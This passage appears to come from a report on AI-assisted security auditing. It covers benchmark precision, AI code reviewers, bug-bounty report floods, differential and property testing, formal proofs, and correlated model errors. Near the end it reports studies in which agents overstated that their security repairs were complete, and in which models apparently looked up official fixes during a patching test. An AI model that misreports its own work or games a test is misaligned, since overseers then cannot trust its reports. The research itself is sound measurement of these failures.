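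A team also can't rely on the models' severity ratings to decide what to check first. The models rated 45% of Echo's issues high or critical, but only 26% kept that rating after validation. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as not a vulnerability. Testing showed that its severity was low. In Cloudflare's CIRCL library, the AI also rated most of the bugs as more severe than the developers did.

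### Why many benchmarks ignore precision

A tester can measure recall with only a list of some real flaws, but measuring precision also requires someone to decide whether every other finding is real, and an agent can produce dozens of them for each project. EVMbench avoids this work by ignoring unlisted findings, and CTFBench avoids it by counting alarms on separate clean code.

ScaBench, an open-source benchmark, is meant to measure both on real smart contracts. It currently has 31 projects from public audit contests held between August 2024 and August 2025, with 555 flaws, 114 of them high severity or critical. Each project comes with the contest's full list of findings, including minor ones, so a flaw that an agent reports but the list lacks is more likely to be false than on EVMbench.

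A judge model compares the tool's findings with each listed flaw several times and takes a majority vote. Each flaw can match only one finding. Partial matches go into a separate category, and the scorer counts the remaining findings as false alarms unless they are labeled informational or best practice. A second report of the same flaw would therefore apparently count as a false alarm, which seems fair because someone has to read it.

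Scoring a tool against human reports is less fair when the tool finds something new. Dedaub's agents found 16 serious flaws that were missing from the human reports, and this method would have counted all 16 as false alarms. Nethermind, which wrote the scoring program and sells a tool that people can score with it, acknowledges this problem. Mistakes in the list of known flaws, like the four that OpenZeppelin identified in EVMbench, can instead make a tool's precision look too high.

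ScaBench also leaves out projects with fewer than five listed flaws or none of high severity. A tool will probably have higher precision on the remaining projects than on a well-reviewed contract with one flaw left, because flaws are more common in them. The auditor in the 1,000-change example did better for the same reason when half the changes were flawed.

### Daily reviews and launches

OpenAI has an AI code reviewer that comments on proposed changes before developers add them to a project. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately gave up some recall for higher precision, because developers will bypass a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to be worth more than it costs:

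```
value = P(correct) × cost saved
        − cost of checking
        − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose catching a bug early saves 3 hours, checking a comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through lost concentration and trust. A comment is then worth making if it has at least a 13% chance of being right, so the auditor with 14% precision would barely be worth using.

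Now suppose the team is about to launch a contract it can't change later, and a missed flaw would cost the equivalent of 1,000 hours of work. With the other figures unchanged, a finding is worth checking if it has at least a 0.04% chance of being right (about 1 in 2,400). For a contract holding $100 million, the threshold would be lower still. Before such a launch, it makes sense to favor recall, run several auditors and pay people to go through the false alarms. Precision matters more in daily review, where most mistakes do less damage and developers get new comments every day.

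The formula treats each alarm separately, but before a launch, someone who has just rejected 200 false alarms may not give the next one a full 15 minutes. Splitting the work among several people, or having another agent try to demonstrate each flaw first, would reduce this problem.

Trębacz and colleagues also favor recall when they use automated checks for mistakes to train models to write code, since a false alarm there doesn't take up a developer's time. But they warn that a model trained too hard to satisfy oversensitive checks may learn to write overly cautious code.

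In their tests, the reviewer had higher recall and precision when it could read the whole project and run code than when it saw only the change. At OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. That is only a rough guide to precision, since developers can ignore a correct comment or follow a mistaken one. The delivery company DoorDash also built a code reviewer that favors precision over recall. DoorDash warns that acceptance rates can make a reviewer look more useful than it is, so it tests reviewers on past code changes instead.

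A reviewer that comments only at fairly high confidence will leave many real flaws unreported, so a review with no comments is weaker evidence that a change is safe. OpenAI's team calls over-reliance a serious risk and warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee. A team that uses a high-precision reviewer every day still needs a separate search that favors recall before launching anything important.

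### The flood of bounty reports

The work of checking a bug bounty report falls on the program rather than the sender, and AI has made reports very easy to write. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites and runs a bug bounty program, says in *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) that its volume of reports has risen by 453% since October 2025. The share of reports whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%.

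HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for other companies, reported similar growth in April 2026. Submissions had risen 76% in a year, reaching a record in March, and about 25% were confirmed exploitable, the same share as before. So for every 1,000 reports a year earlier, there were now 1,760. The number of exploitable ones rose from about 250 to 440, but HackerOne and its customers also had about 570 more reports to read and reject.

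Programs probably vary widely around this average. Elastic, a software company that uses HackerOne, previously received 600 to 850 reports a year. It says that AI-written reports increased sharply in the first half of 2026 and that the share of useful reports fell. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports they close as merely informative or not applicable.

In *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) writes that reports have increased especially sharply for programs with open-source code, partly because several people run similar tools on the same code and report the same flaws. A duplicate can waste a reviewer's time even when the flaw is real. By Lee's figures, report volume in the third quarter of 2026 was the highest on record, 130% above a year earlier, but the share of useful reports was improving. Lee is HackerOne's vice president of operations, so he has an interest in presenting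 the increase as manageable.

HackerOne now requires people to prove their identity before they submit reports to a paid program. It also uses AI agents to close obvious spam, duplicates and reports that don't qualify. These agents process nearly half of all reports, and Lee says they are at least as accurate as human analysts on such cases.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure because most reports aren't exploitable. If 25% are exploitable, an agent that closed every report would be right 75% of the time but miss every real flaw. HackerOne's agents are supposed to close only clear cases, and a person reviews the report if the sender objects, but Lee doesn't say how many real flaws the agents have closed by mistake.

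According to Splunk, curl stopped paying for bug reports, the software company Superthread closed its bug bounty program, and Winston AI temporarily closed its public one. These changes reduce false alarms, but they also remove the reward for finding a real flaw.

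## Findings that can be checked by proof, test or exploit

An auditor who reports a flaw claims that at least one input makes the code go wrong, and anyone can confirm this by running the code on that input. Hornby confirmed the Orchard flaw by running an exploit on a private test network. A report of no flaws is a claim about every input, so a single run can't confirm it. Earlier reviewers who saw nothing wrong with Orchard's circuit therefore could not have tested their conclusion in the same way.

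A demonstration also saves time. zkao's report on OpenVM's pairing check included one, and zkSecurity needed only a quick look to decide the bug was worth sending to the developers.

Running more tests strengthens a report of no flaws, but only to a limited extent. If a million random inputs all give the right answer, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million (the 95% upper limit). But a 64-bit input has about 18 quintillion possible values, so more than 50 trillion of them could still fail, and an attacker can choose one of those. Trying every input is practical only for small components. Kolozyan and colleagues describe a check of the zkVM Jolt that tried every input to lookup tables of up to 65,536 entries and random inputs to larger ones.

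A reported flaw is easy to confirm only if the tester can tell that something went wrong. Tools called sanitizers catch memory errors by stopping the program when it reads or writes outside its own memory, so an agent can discard most of its false reports automatically. Cryptographic flaws usually give no such signal. A library that accepts a forged certificate returns "valid", just as it does for a genuine one, so the tester needs another way to know the right answer.

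### Comparing libraries on the same input

Villa, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Chai*, use other libraries to determine the right answer. Their system, built at UC Berkeley, sends the same message to many libraries that implement the same standard and looks for disagreements. It covers 47 libraries in eight programming languages and three kinds of message: X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity; JWTs, tokens that often show that a user has logged in; and SAML messages, which let one login work across several services.

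The search starts from a message that all the libraries accept. A language model proposes changes to it, and an ordinary program builds and signs the altered message. Suppose 2 of 13 certificate libraries accept the result and the other 11 reject it. The 2 are probably wrong, though the standard may allow both answers. Chai then checks each disagreement as follows:

1. It sends the identical message again, to rule out a library that behaves randomly.
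2. It undoes the changes one at a time and keeps only those needed to cause the disagreement.
3. A language model helps sort the disagreement into one of four classes: a vulnerability, a bug that this kind of attacker couldn't exploit, an ambiguity in the standard, or a harmless difference.
4. A person reviews every report before it goes to the developers.

Agents investigate ambiguities further. For example, some JWT libraries accept more than one spelling of the same token, which is harmless unless an application assumes that each token has only one. Agents look for applications that make this assumption and try to build proofs of concept. Chai reruns the best one on a clean machine before a person reviews it.

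The most serious flaw was in wolfSSL, a library used in billions of devices. To check a website's certificate, wolfSSL temporarily trusts the intermediate certificates that the website supplies. It should stop trusting any that don't lead back to a trusted authority. In some cases it didn't, so it could accept a website's certificate because an untrusted certificate had signed it. wolfSSL's developers reproduced the problem within about 90 minutes and fixed it in version 5.9.2.

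Villa and colleagues report over 100 vulnerabilities, but most are still uncertain. They list 16 flaws in libraries, all of which they confirmed themselves, and developers have acknowledged the ones in certificate libraries. Most of the other findings are in applications. Agents had produced proofs of concept for 159 projects, which the researchers were still sorting through. Each disclosure takes them 2 to 5 hours to prepare, so 159 would take roughly 300 to 800 hours.

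The researchers also had two coding agents look for a certificate flaw in wolfSSL by reading its code. Each agent had 30 runs, some with a hint about where to look. Codex with GPT-5.5 found neither of the two wolfSSL flaws that Chai found. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found the one described above only once and the other more often. Villa and colleagues give its score on the second flaw without a hint as 7 out of 10 in one place and 10 out of 10 in another. The 30 Claude runs cost about $123 in total, compared with $52.50 for Chai's whole search of the certificate libraries.

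This comparison favors Chai because the researchers chose flaws that it had already found. The price also leaves out the roughly 20,000 lines of code behind Chai's certificate search. But an earlier audit of wolfSSL with Claude Mythos found neither flaw, which is further evidence that comparing libraries can expose flaws that agents miss when reading code.

Chai can't detect a mistake that appears in every library, or a flaw in the standard itself. It also needs several programs that accept the same message. One zkVM's verifier can't check another zkVM's proofs, so Chai's method would not find a missing constraint in a zkVM.

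### A dishonest prover and a known answer

Hochrainer and colleagues solved this problem for zkVMs by generating programs whose correct output they knew in advance. Their tool, ARGUZZ, is a conventional one, with no language model as auditor. It writes a random calculation, rewrites it in an equivalent form, and combines the two into one program that compares the results:

```
first  = a % (b + c)
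second = a % ((c + 0) + b)
output = SUCCESS if first equals second, otherwise OOPS
```

(The % sign means "remainder after division".) ARGUZZ first runs the program honestly. A crash reveals a completeness bug, and "OOPS" reveals either a completeness bug or a soundness bug. If the output is "SUCCESS", ARGUZZ runs the program again as a cheating prover, which should change the output to "OOPS". If the verifier still accepts the proof, that proof demonstrates a soundness bug.

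ARGUZZ found eleven bugs in RISC Zero, Nexus and Jolt. Three affected soundness and eight affected completeness. The RISC Zero flaw that allowed a wrong remainder turned out to affect every instruction that used three registers, and the developers changed 43 files to fix it.

This tool is a useful benchmark for AI auditors because it doesn't read code, yet it found a critical flaw that human audits had missed. But someone has to adapt it to each zkVM, and it tests only the faults it is programmed to create. It found nothing in OpenVM, SP1 or Pico. Its random calculations wouldn't have reached code like OpenVM's pairing library, where zkao found a critical bug in 2026.

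An agent could also combine the two approaches by corrupting a value it suspects is unconstrained and checking whether the verifier rejects the proof. Axiom's agents did something similar when they got Starknet's verifiers to accept a wrong multiplication.

### Testing the assumptions behind a clean verdict

Agents often run code to check a flaw they suspect. When an agent decides that a function is safe, it usually moves on, and nobody tests the reasoning. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) argue in *CODE-AUGUR* that a clean verdict therefore depends on assumptions the agent inferred and never checked. A developer who receives such a verdict can't tell whether the agent examined the code properly or misunderstood it.

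One example is a flaw from the AI Cyber Challenge in Little CMS, a color-management library. The program records the number of color channels in two places, and the numbers should match. The code checks this but makes an exception for one special format, so a crafted file can give 13 channels in one place and 1 in the other. The program later reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. An agent could easily see the check and conclude that the code is safe.

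The researchers' system, also called CODE-AUGUR, makes the agent write such an assumption into the program as an assertion, a line that reports an error if a condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that breaks the assertion. If it finds one, the agent decides whether the code has a bug or the assumption was wrong. If the assumption was wrong, the agent corrects it and the fuzzer searches again. The system reports a bug only if it can produce an input that triggers it.

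Luo and colleagues compared it with Claude Code and with ATLANTIS, the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. One test set came from that competition and the other from flaws that became public between February and April 2026. These are the combined results with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| System | Listed flaws found | Other bugs found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CODE-AUGUR | 41 of 63 (65%) | 76 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 (67%) | 38 |
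| ATLANTIS | 34 of 61 (56%) | 31 |

The paper's main result is that CODE-AUGUR found 34% to 370% more bugs than the other systems, depending on the model and test set. But in this table, its whole improvement over Claude Code comes from bugs that weren't on the list, and recall on the listed flaws was about the same. CODE-AUGUR cost about $45 per audit, compared with $16 for Claude Code, and the researchers didn't test whether spending the same amount on repeated runs of Claude Code would have found as many bugs.

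The assertions seem to have helped. Broken assertions led to 45 of the 117 bugs that CODE-AUGUR found with Claude, and ordinary code review led to 54. Outside the two test sets, the system found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them. Still, it missed 16 of the 24 listed flaws in the newer set while finding 50 other bugs in the same programs, so code it doesn't flag could easily contain more.

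An assertion can stay useful after the audit. In gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers, the agent asserted that the number of visible satellites would never exceed 184, the size of a list. The developers fixed one crash within a day, but the assertion still failed because other code could store a larger number. They spent four months fixing related cases. Eventually a legitimate receiver reported more than 184 satellites, which showed that the limit was too low.

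Luo and colleagues tested general software. For smart contracts, the method looks promising. In the vault example, an agent could write down that a withdrawal must never cost fewer shares than it is worth:

```
assert shares * totalTokens >= amount * totalShares
```

With 300 tokens and 100 shares, this assertion fails for every amount that isn't a multiple of 3, so a fuzzer would break it almost immediately. The method would work less well on the Orchard circuit. An agent could assert that the circuit's copies of the point equal the real one, but the honest software always copies the point correctly, so a fuzzer running that software would never break the assertion. To find the flaw this way, the fuzzer would have to imitate a dishonest prover.

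Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, also have a model infer what developers assumed, but the model then judges each assumption by reasoning alone. Given functions that contained 50 recently disclosed flaws, their tool correctly explained 39 (78%), while the best competing tool explained 68%. Liu and Böhme's tool produced about 308 reports in total, or 7.9 for each of the 39 flaws. They think many of the other reports could be real, so they treat 7.9 as the worst case for the person who has to read them.

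Both methods depend on inferring the right assumption. Inferring it may be the hardest part, since Anthropic's model found nearly twice as many bugs by code review when it was given the rule that the code broke.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof can cover every input, which testing usually can't. When Trail of Bits prepared to audit Miden, its agents modeled Miden's virtual machine in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Dahlgren reports that this work produced 95 proofs of correctness, covering a large component of Miden's core library.

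One procedure in that library tests whether a 256-bit number is zero. The number arrives as eight 32-bit pieces. A correctness theorem for it might read:

```
for all a1, ..., a8, each below 2^32:
    run(eqz, a1, ..., a8) = 1 if every piece is 0, otherwise 0
```

There are 2^256 possible inputs, far too many to test, and a proof would cover all of them. However, "run" in the theorem means running on the Lean model of the machine, so if the model handles an instruction differently from the real machine, the theorem may not hold for the real one. The model also describes how Miden executes a program, not the constraints that stop a prover from lying about the execution. A missing constraint could let someone prove a false result even if all 95 theorems are correct.

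The theorem also assumes that each piece is below 2^32, so it doesn't apply if a dishonest prover can supply a larger value and nothing checks it. Miden's forged-signature flaw came from a similar unchecked value.

The other tools the agents built also needed checking. One was a decompiler, which translates Miden's assembly code into a more readable form. An error in it could hide a flaw from an auditor who read only the translation, so the team limited it to code it could translate correctly and had agents compare random samples of its output with the original.

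A theorem can also be true but useless. For example, someone could prove in Lean that the flawed vault always pays out exactly the amount the user requests, but the user could still withdraw 2 tokens without giving up any shares. Kolozyan and colleagues warn that a proof checker accepts misstated theorems as well as useful ones, so people have to review the statement itself.

Specifications contain ordinary mistakes as well. Symbolic Software (2026), which is in a dispute with Cryspen, describes one in Cryspen's verified library for ML-KEM, a US standard for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. One step expands compressed numbers and should expand 0 to 0. The code did this, but the specification gave a different answer. No valid proof can show that code matches a specification it contradicts, so the library's proofs presumably skipped this step or assumed that the two matched. A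 developer who changed the code to match the specification would have introduced a bug.

No zkVM had a complete proof of correctness by July 2026, according to Kolozyan and colleagues. The existing proofs mostly show that the constraints for individual instructions are sound. OpenVM's, for example, assume that the argument connecting its components is sound. The Ethereum Foundation lists the unproven assumptions behind the proofs for another zkVM, SP1, including the correctness of the software that translates its constraints from Rust into Lean. A proof also applies only to the verified version of the code. RISC Zero addresses this by running an automated circuit checker routinely during development.

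AI has made proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind's agents proved key security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Those proofs run to about 6.5 million lines and depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine description, which no proof checks. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on these unchecked lines, which are 0.4% of the text but still a lot to read carefully.

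The reviewer also has to trust the proof checker. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents have found vulnerabilities in Lean's own checker. Lean, which he created, now comes with four additional checkers. Its standard command for rechecking a proof uses only the official checker, but users can also run the other four. Claude wrote one of the four under close human supervision and proved that it is logically consistent, although the official checker had to check that proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code, and says nobody had yet run these tests systematically on the large set of mathematical results OpenAI released in October.

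### Where practitioners trust language models

Kolozyan and colleagues contacted 200 people who work on zero-knowledge systems, mostly through personal channels, and received 48 survey responses. People interested in security tools may have been more likely to reply. Only 12 respondents were auditors, so one person's answer can change a percentage for that group by 8 points.

The respondents trusted language models most to confirm suspected flaws, write proofs of concept and analyze conventional application code. They had less trust in the models' reasoning about circuits and proof systems, which makes sense because a model's opinion that a circuit is sound is hard to check, whereas a proof of concept can be tested by running it. 83% of the auditors still reviewed code manually, and 67% used AI tools.

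The survey also asked which kinds of flaw are hard to find by hand and which ones current tools cover adequately. "Tools" here includes language models:

| Kind of flaw | Hard to find by hand | Adequately covered by tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under-constrained circuits | 72% | 70% |
| Proof-system flaws | 60% | 15% |
| Code that doesn't do what its developer intended | 53% | 30% |
| Misuse of cryptographic building blocks | 33% | 12% |
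| Faulty connections between systems | 26% | 5% |

The 70% figure for under-constrained circuits looks too optimistic, at least for conventional tools. In the same paper, six of these tools together caught only 20% of real circuit flaws in their original projects, and most of those flaws were missing or inadequate constraints. A developer who believes that tools already cover this problem may trust a clean result too much.

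## AI auditors reviewing AI-written code

AI now writes much of the code that auditors check. When Anthropic filed for its stock market listing in October 2026, it reported that Claude writes about 90% of the company's code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Anthropic sells Claude as a coding model, so it probably uses it more than most companies do.

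People can't read code as fast as AI can write it, which is the main argument for having AI review it. Dedaub's experiment showed that AI review is also cheap. AI sometimes finds flaws that experts have overlooked for years, as in the Orchard case. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in one week, its engineers and models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber found hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects. Trail of Bits ran this project with OpenAI, so both have an interest in the result. According to CyberScoop, some people argue that AI could find and fix flaws nearly as fast as AI-written code introduces them.

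This argument assumes that AI reviewers are good at finding flaws in AI-written code. People wrote Orchard's circuit, and probably most of the contracts in EVMbench and in Dedaub's old audits. A model that catches people's mistakes could still overlook its own. In Mahmud's hardware test, where AI wrote most of the bugs, models missed only 5.6%, but the test included only bugs that ordinary simulations had already exposed.

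### Why shared mistakes matter

Suppose an AI writer puts a flaw in 10% of its changes, and a reviewer missed 20% of the flaws in a benchmark. If the reviewer also misses 20% of this writer's flaws, 2% of the changes will be flawed without anyone noticing. But the two models may share misunderstandings. If the reviewer misses 60% of the flaws that this particular writer makes, 6% of the changes will be flawed and unnoticed:

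```
unrelated mistakes = 10% × 20% = 2%
shared mistakes    = 10% × 60% = 6%
```

The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so the team can't tell from the score which case it is in. If the reviewer raises no false alarms, a change it passes has a 2.2% chance of being flawed in the first case (2 / 92) and a 6.3% chance in the second (6 / 96).

A second reviewer helps only if it finds flaws the first one missed. If the first misses 6% of flaws, a second that catches 80% of those leaves 1.2% undetected, while one that catches only 10% leaves 5.4%.

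Two models might make the same mistake because they learned the same misconception in training, because the problem is hard for every model, or because they are relying on the same incorrect specification. Switching to another company's model could help with a misconception, but it won't correct the specification.

### Mistakes that models have in common

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

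More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer added only about 2 points of agreement on one leaderboard and 7 on another, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. So a team that switches to an equally accurate reviewer from another company may gain less independence than it expects.

These percentages can't be used as miss rates for code review. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. A code reviewer can also examine the writer's reasoning and often run the code. But Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own and overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

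Shared mistakes also make voting less useful. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Auditors can do better than a vote when a finding can be tested. If one model out of 15 reports a flaw and supplies a working demonstration, the flaw is real even if the other 14 disagree. When a finding can't be tested, someone has to decide which model to believe, and the majority may be wrong.

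### Models that review their own code

In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models convert short functions from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so a model that copies the division unchanged produces code that runs but behaves differently. On 20 functions affected by differences like this, the models changed the behavior in 262 of 660 attempts (40%). They tended to fail on the same functions, and on each of a few functions, at least eight of the 11 models failed however the researchers worded the instructions.

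Each model then judged its own conversions in a separate call, without being told that it had written them. The models approved 83 of the 262 faulty conversions (32%). Three models gave 70 of these approvals, and six gave none. Those six may have reviewed the code carefully, or they may have just rejected a lot of code, including correct conversions.

In one case, a model correctly explained that division works differently in the two versions of Python, but then reasoned that the behavior would stay the same because the new code used the same operator. An auditor that reasoned this way about a vault could state the right rounding rule and still approve code that breaks it. The newest of the 11 models was GPT-5.1 and some were much smaller, so the 32% figure is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

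Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested newer models on 116 programming contest problems. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions, and each then reviewed both its own and the other's. The reviewer could return the draft unchanged or correct it, but couldn't run it. Hidden tests decided whether each program was right. The paper's results give these counts:

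| Writer | Reviewer | Faulty drafts fixed | Correct drafts broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |

Claude failed to fix 21% of GPT-5.5's faulty drafts and 70% of its own. Anyone who had tested Claude's reviewing only on GPT-5.5's code would have greatly overestimated how well it reviews its own. The seven faulty drafts it left unfixed are 6% of the 116 problems, about the same share as in the example with shared mistakes.

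Claude and GPT-5.5 each fixed only three of Claude's ten incorrect drafts, so this result doesn't show that Claude is especially bad at fixing its own mistakes. Claude wrote many more correct solutions than GPT-5.5 did, and the few problems it got wrong may have been hard for both models. With only ten drafts, Claude's long-run fix rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Self-review was clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.5, which fixed nearly two thirds of its own faulty drafts for about 12 cents more per problem. The worst combination was GPT-5.5 reviewing Claude's code, where GPT-5.5 broke 13 correct programs and fixed three faulty ones. A reviewer that only reported problems would do less harm than one that rewrites the code, but someone would have to separate its false alarms from real flaws.

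### Cryptographic code and the wrong scanner

AI-written code was still frequently failing security checks in October 2026, although Claude and GPT-6 ranked highest (Fadilpašić, 2026, *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*). There is less evidence on cryptographic code. In *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code*, Elsayed, Fulton and Yang (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek Coder for Rust programs that encrypt and decrypt messages. All three models are well behind the current frontier.

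The two encryption methods in the study need a nonce, a number that the program must never use twice with the same key. Reusing one can reveal information about the messages and let an attacker forge new ones. A program that reuses a nonce still encrypts and decrypts correctly, and Rust's compiler doesn't check for reuse.

Only 56 of the 240 programs compiled. CodeQL, a general security scanner, raised two alarms on these 56, and both were false. The researchers then ran their own scanner, which has nine rules for cryptographic mistakes. It flagged 57% of the same programs, and the researchers report no false alarms.

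The 57% figure should be treated with some caution. The researchers wrote the rules themselves, and one rule flags programs that crash when encryption fails, which is usually less serious than a reused nonce. They also turned off random variation in the models' output, then took ten samples for each combination of model, encryption method and prompt. Many of the ten could be nearly identical, so the 240 programs may be closer to 24 independent tests.

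One prompt asked the models to explain how to generate nonces safely before writing code. Only 6.7% of the resulting programs compiled, the lowest rate of the four prompts. As with the Python conversions, a model that could state a rule couldn't always apply it. The study tested scanners, not AI auditors, so it's unclear how many of the flaws a language model would have caught.

### AI-written security patches

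A security patch is a particularly risky kind of AI-written code, because people who install it may stop worrying about the flaw. The password-manager company 1Password tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, including ones in Chrome, the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. It deliberately chose flaws with complicated fixes. The models produced 6,480 patches, and the company excluded 400 because the model had apparently looked for the official fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these results for the rest:

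| Outcome | Share of patches |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed the flaw without unwanted changes | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behavior by mistake | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some prompts deliberately included wrong information about the cause or the fix. The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when prompts contained only correct information and fell to 15% when they contained incorrect information. A reviewer given the same mistaken explanation of a flaw as the writer may approve a patch that fixes the wrong thing.

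The study also tests AI reviewers, because language models graded the patches. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had the model that wrote each patch grade it in a fresh session, had the other model grade it too, and averaged the two grades. According to flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile critique that cites later pages of the paper, the automated grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. The study's 26% figure could therefore be quite inaccurate.

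One of the grading failures involved the Linux flaw. GPT-5.5 brought back the same off-by-one error, in which a program counts one too many or one too few, in 129 of its 400 patches (32%), and Claude did so in 119 of 383 (31%). The AI graders caught the error in only 24 of these 248 patches, but the Linux maintainers' first fix, which the graders used as the correct answer, also contained it.

Two companies' models and the human maintainers all made the same mistake, and the graders mostly approved it. This could easily happen in an ordinary audit, where a reviewer compares new code with a trusted reference. The models had an answer key that marked the error as correct, so the result isn't good evidence that they couldn't see it. Some prompts also contained guidance about the fix, which might have led the models toward the faulty version.

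Trail of Bits had broader objections to the study, which Wheeler summarizes in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Trail of Bits complained that some prompts told the model to apply the wrong fix or forbade testing, and that 1Password used default reasoning settings instead of the highest ones. By its count, 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit supplied with the task, but it says this figure is too generous because a patch can block one exploit and leave the flaw open to another.

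There are personal and commercial ties on both sides of this dispute. The 1Password paper criticizes two patches from Patch the Planet, Trail of Bits' project with OpenAI. In *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, Hussain (2026) notes that she and all three of the paper's authors used to work at Trail of Bits. She also criticizes them for claiming that little earlier research existed.

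Other evidence suggests that 26% is too low for typical flaws but that complete repairs are still hard. Wheeler describes PatchBench, a 2026 test on C and C++ code that checks whether a patch fixes the whole flaw and keeps the program working. The best agent solved 59% of its 213 tasks. Every agent failed on 67 of them (31%), so running several of the agents would not have helped with those tasks.

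1Password had no human comparison group. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a separate study of people and AI fixing vulnerabilities, included a small pilot in which people worked without AI. They produced secure fixes in 7 of 16 attempts (44%), and another 5 timed out. The tasks differed, so the 44% can't be compared directly with 1Password's 26%, but people clearly often fail at this work too.

### Agents' claims about their own repairs

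If agents knew when their repairs had failed, a team could find out by asking them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, compared what agents said about their repairs with the results of external tests. They scored the work with programs rather than judge models. Some tasks involved weaknesses in cryptographic constructions and protocols, and others came from five private software environments, which included flaws not yet described publicly.

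The researchers read a sample of the agents' records and looked for claims that a repair was complete. In the private environments, 9 of 12 such claims were wrong, meaning the repair got less than full marks. In the cryptographic tasks, 1 of 5 was wrong. Five claims are too few to show that agents judge cryptographic repairs more accurately, since the long-run error rate there could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

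In some cases, agents also claimed that their repairs had passed both the security tests and the tests of normal behavior. Of these repairs, 7 of 10 in the private environments and 2 of 4 in the cryptographic tasks fell short of full marks. Heldt and colleagues say this shows that the agents overstated their success but doesn't establish that they meant to deceive anyone.

Code that blocked the original exploit was sometimes still vulnerable to another. The researchers looked at 524 periods in which the original exploit had stopped working and they had tried at least one other. Another exploit succeeded in 92 of them (18%). Some of these periods came from the middle of an agent's work, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower.

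The researchers also ran repeated contests in which an attacking agent could read the defender's patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the source code. However, the attacker also won whenever the patch broke the program, and the researchers examined only five selected rounds in detail, so it's unclear how many of the 115 wins were successful attacks on a working repair.

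Telling the agent how to review its work made little difference. In nine comparisons using GPT-6 Sol, structured instructions for self-review gave the same score as a generic request eight times and a much better score once. In one case, an agent wrongly concluded that no vulnerability existed and withdrew this conclusion during the structured review, but the patch it then wrote still scored zero. Every agent was asked to review its work in some way, so the experiment didn't test whether self-review itself helps.

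### Using a different model or a fresh session

A common recommendation is to have code reviewed by a different model from the one that wrote it. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this on 30 Korean documents and programs written by Claude Opus 4.6 and containing 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43%.

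Part of the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. On the 29 items for which all the reviews worked, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be chance. The two models also found many of the same errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. If their results had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 24, and together they would have found 96 different errors instead of 85.

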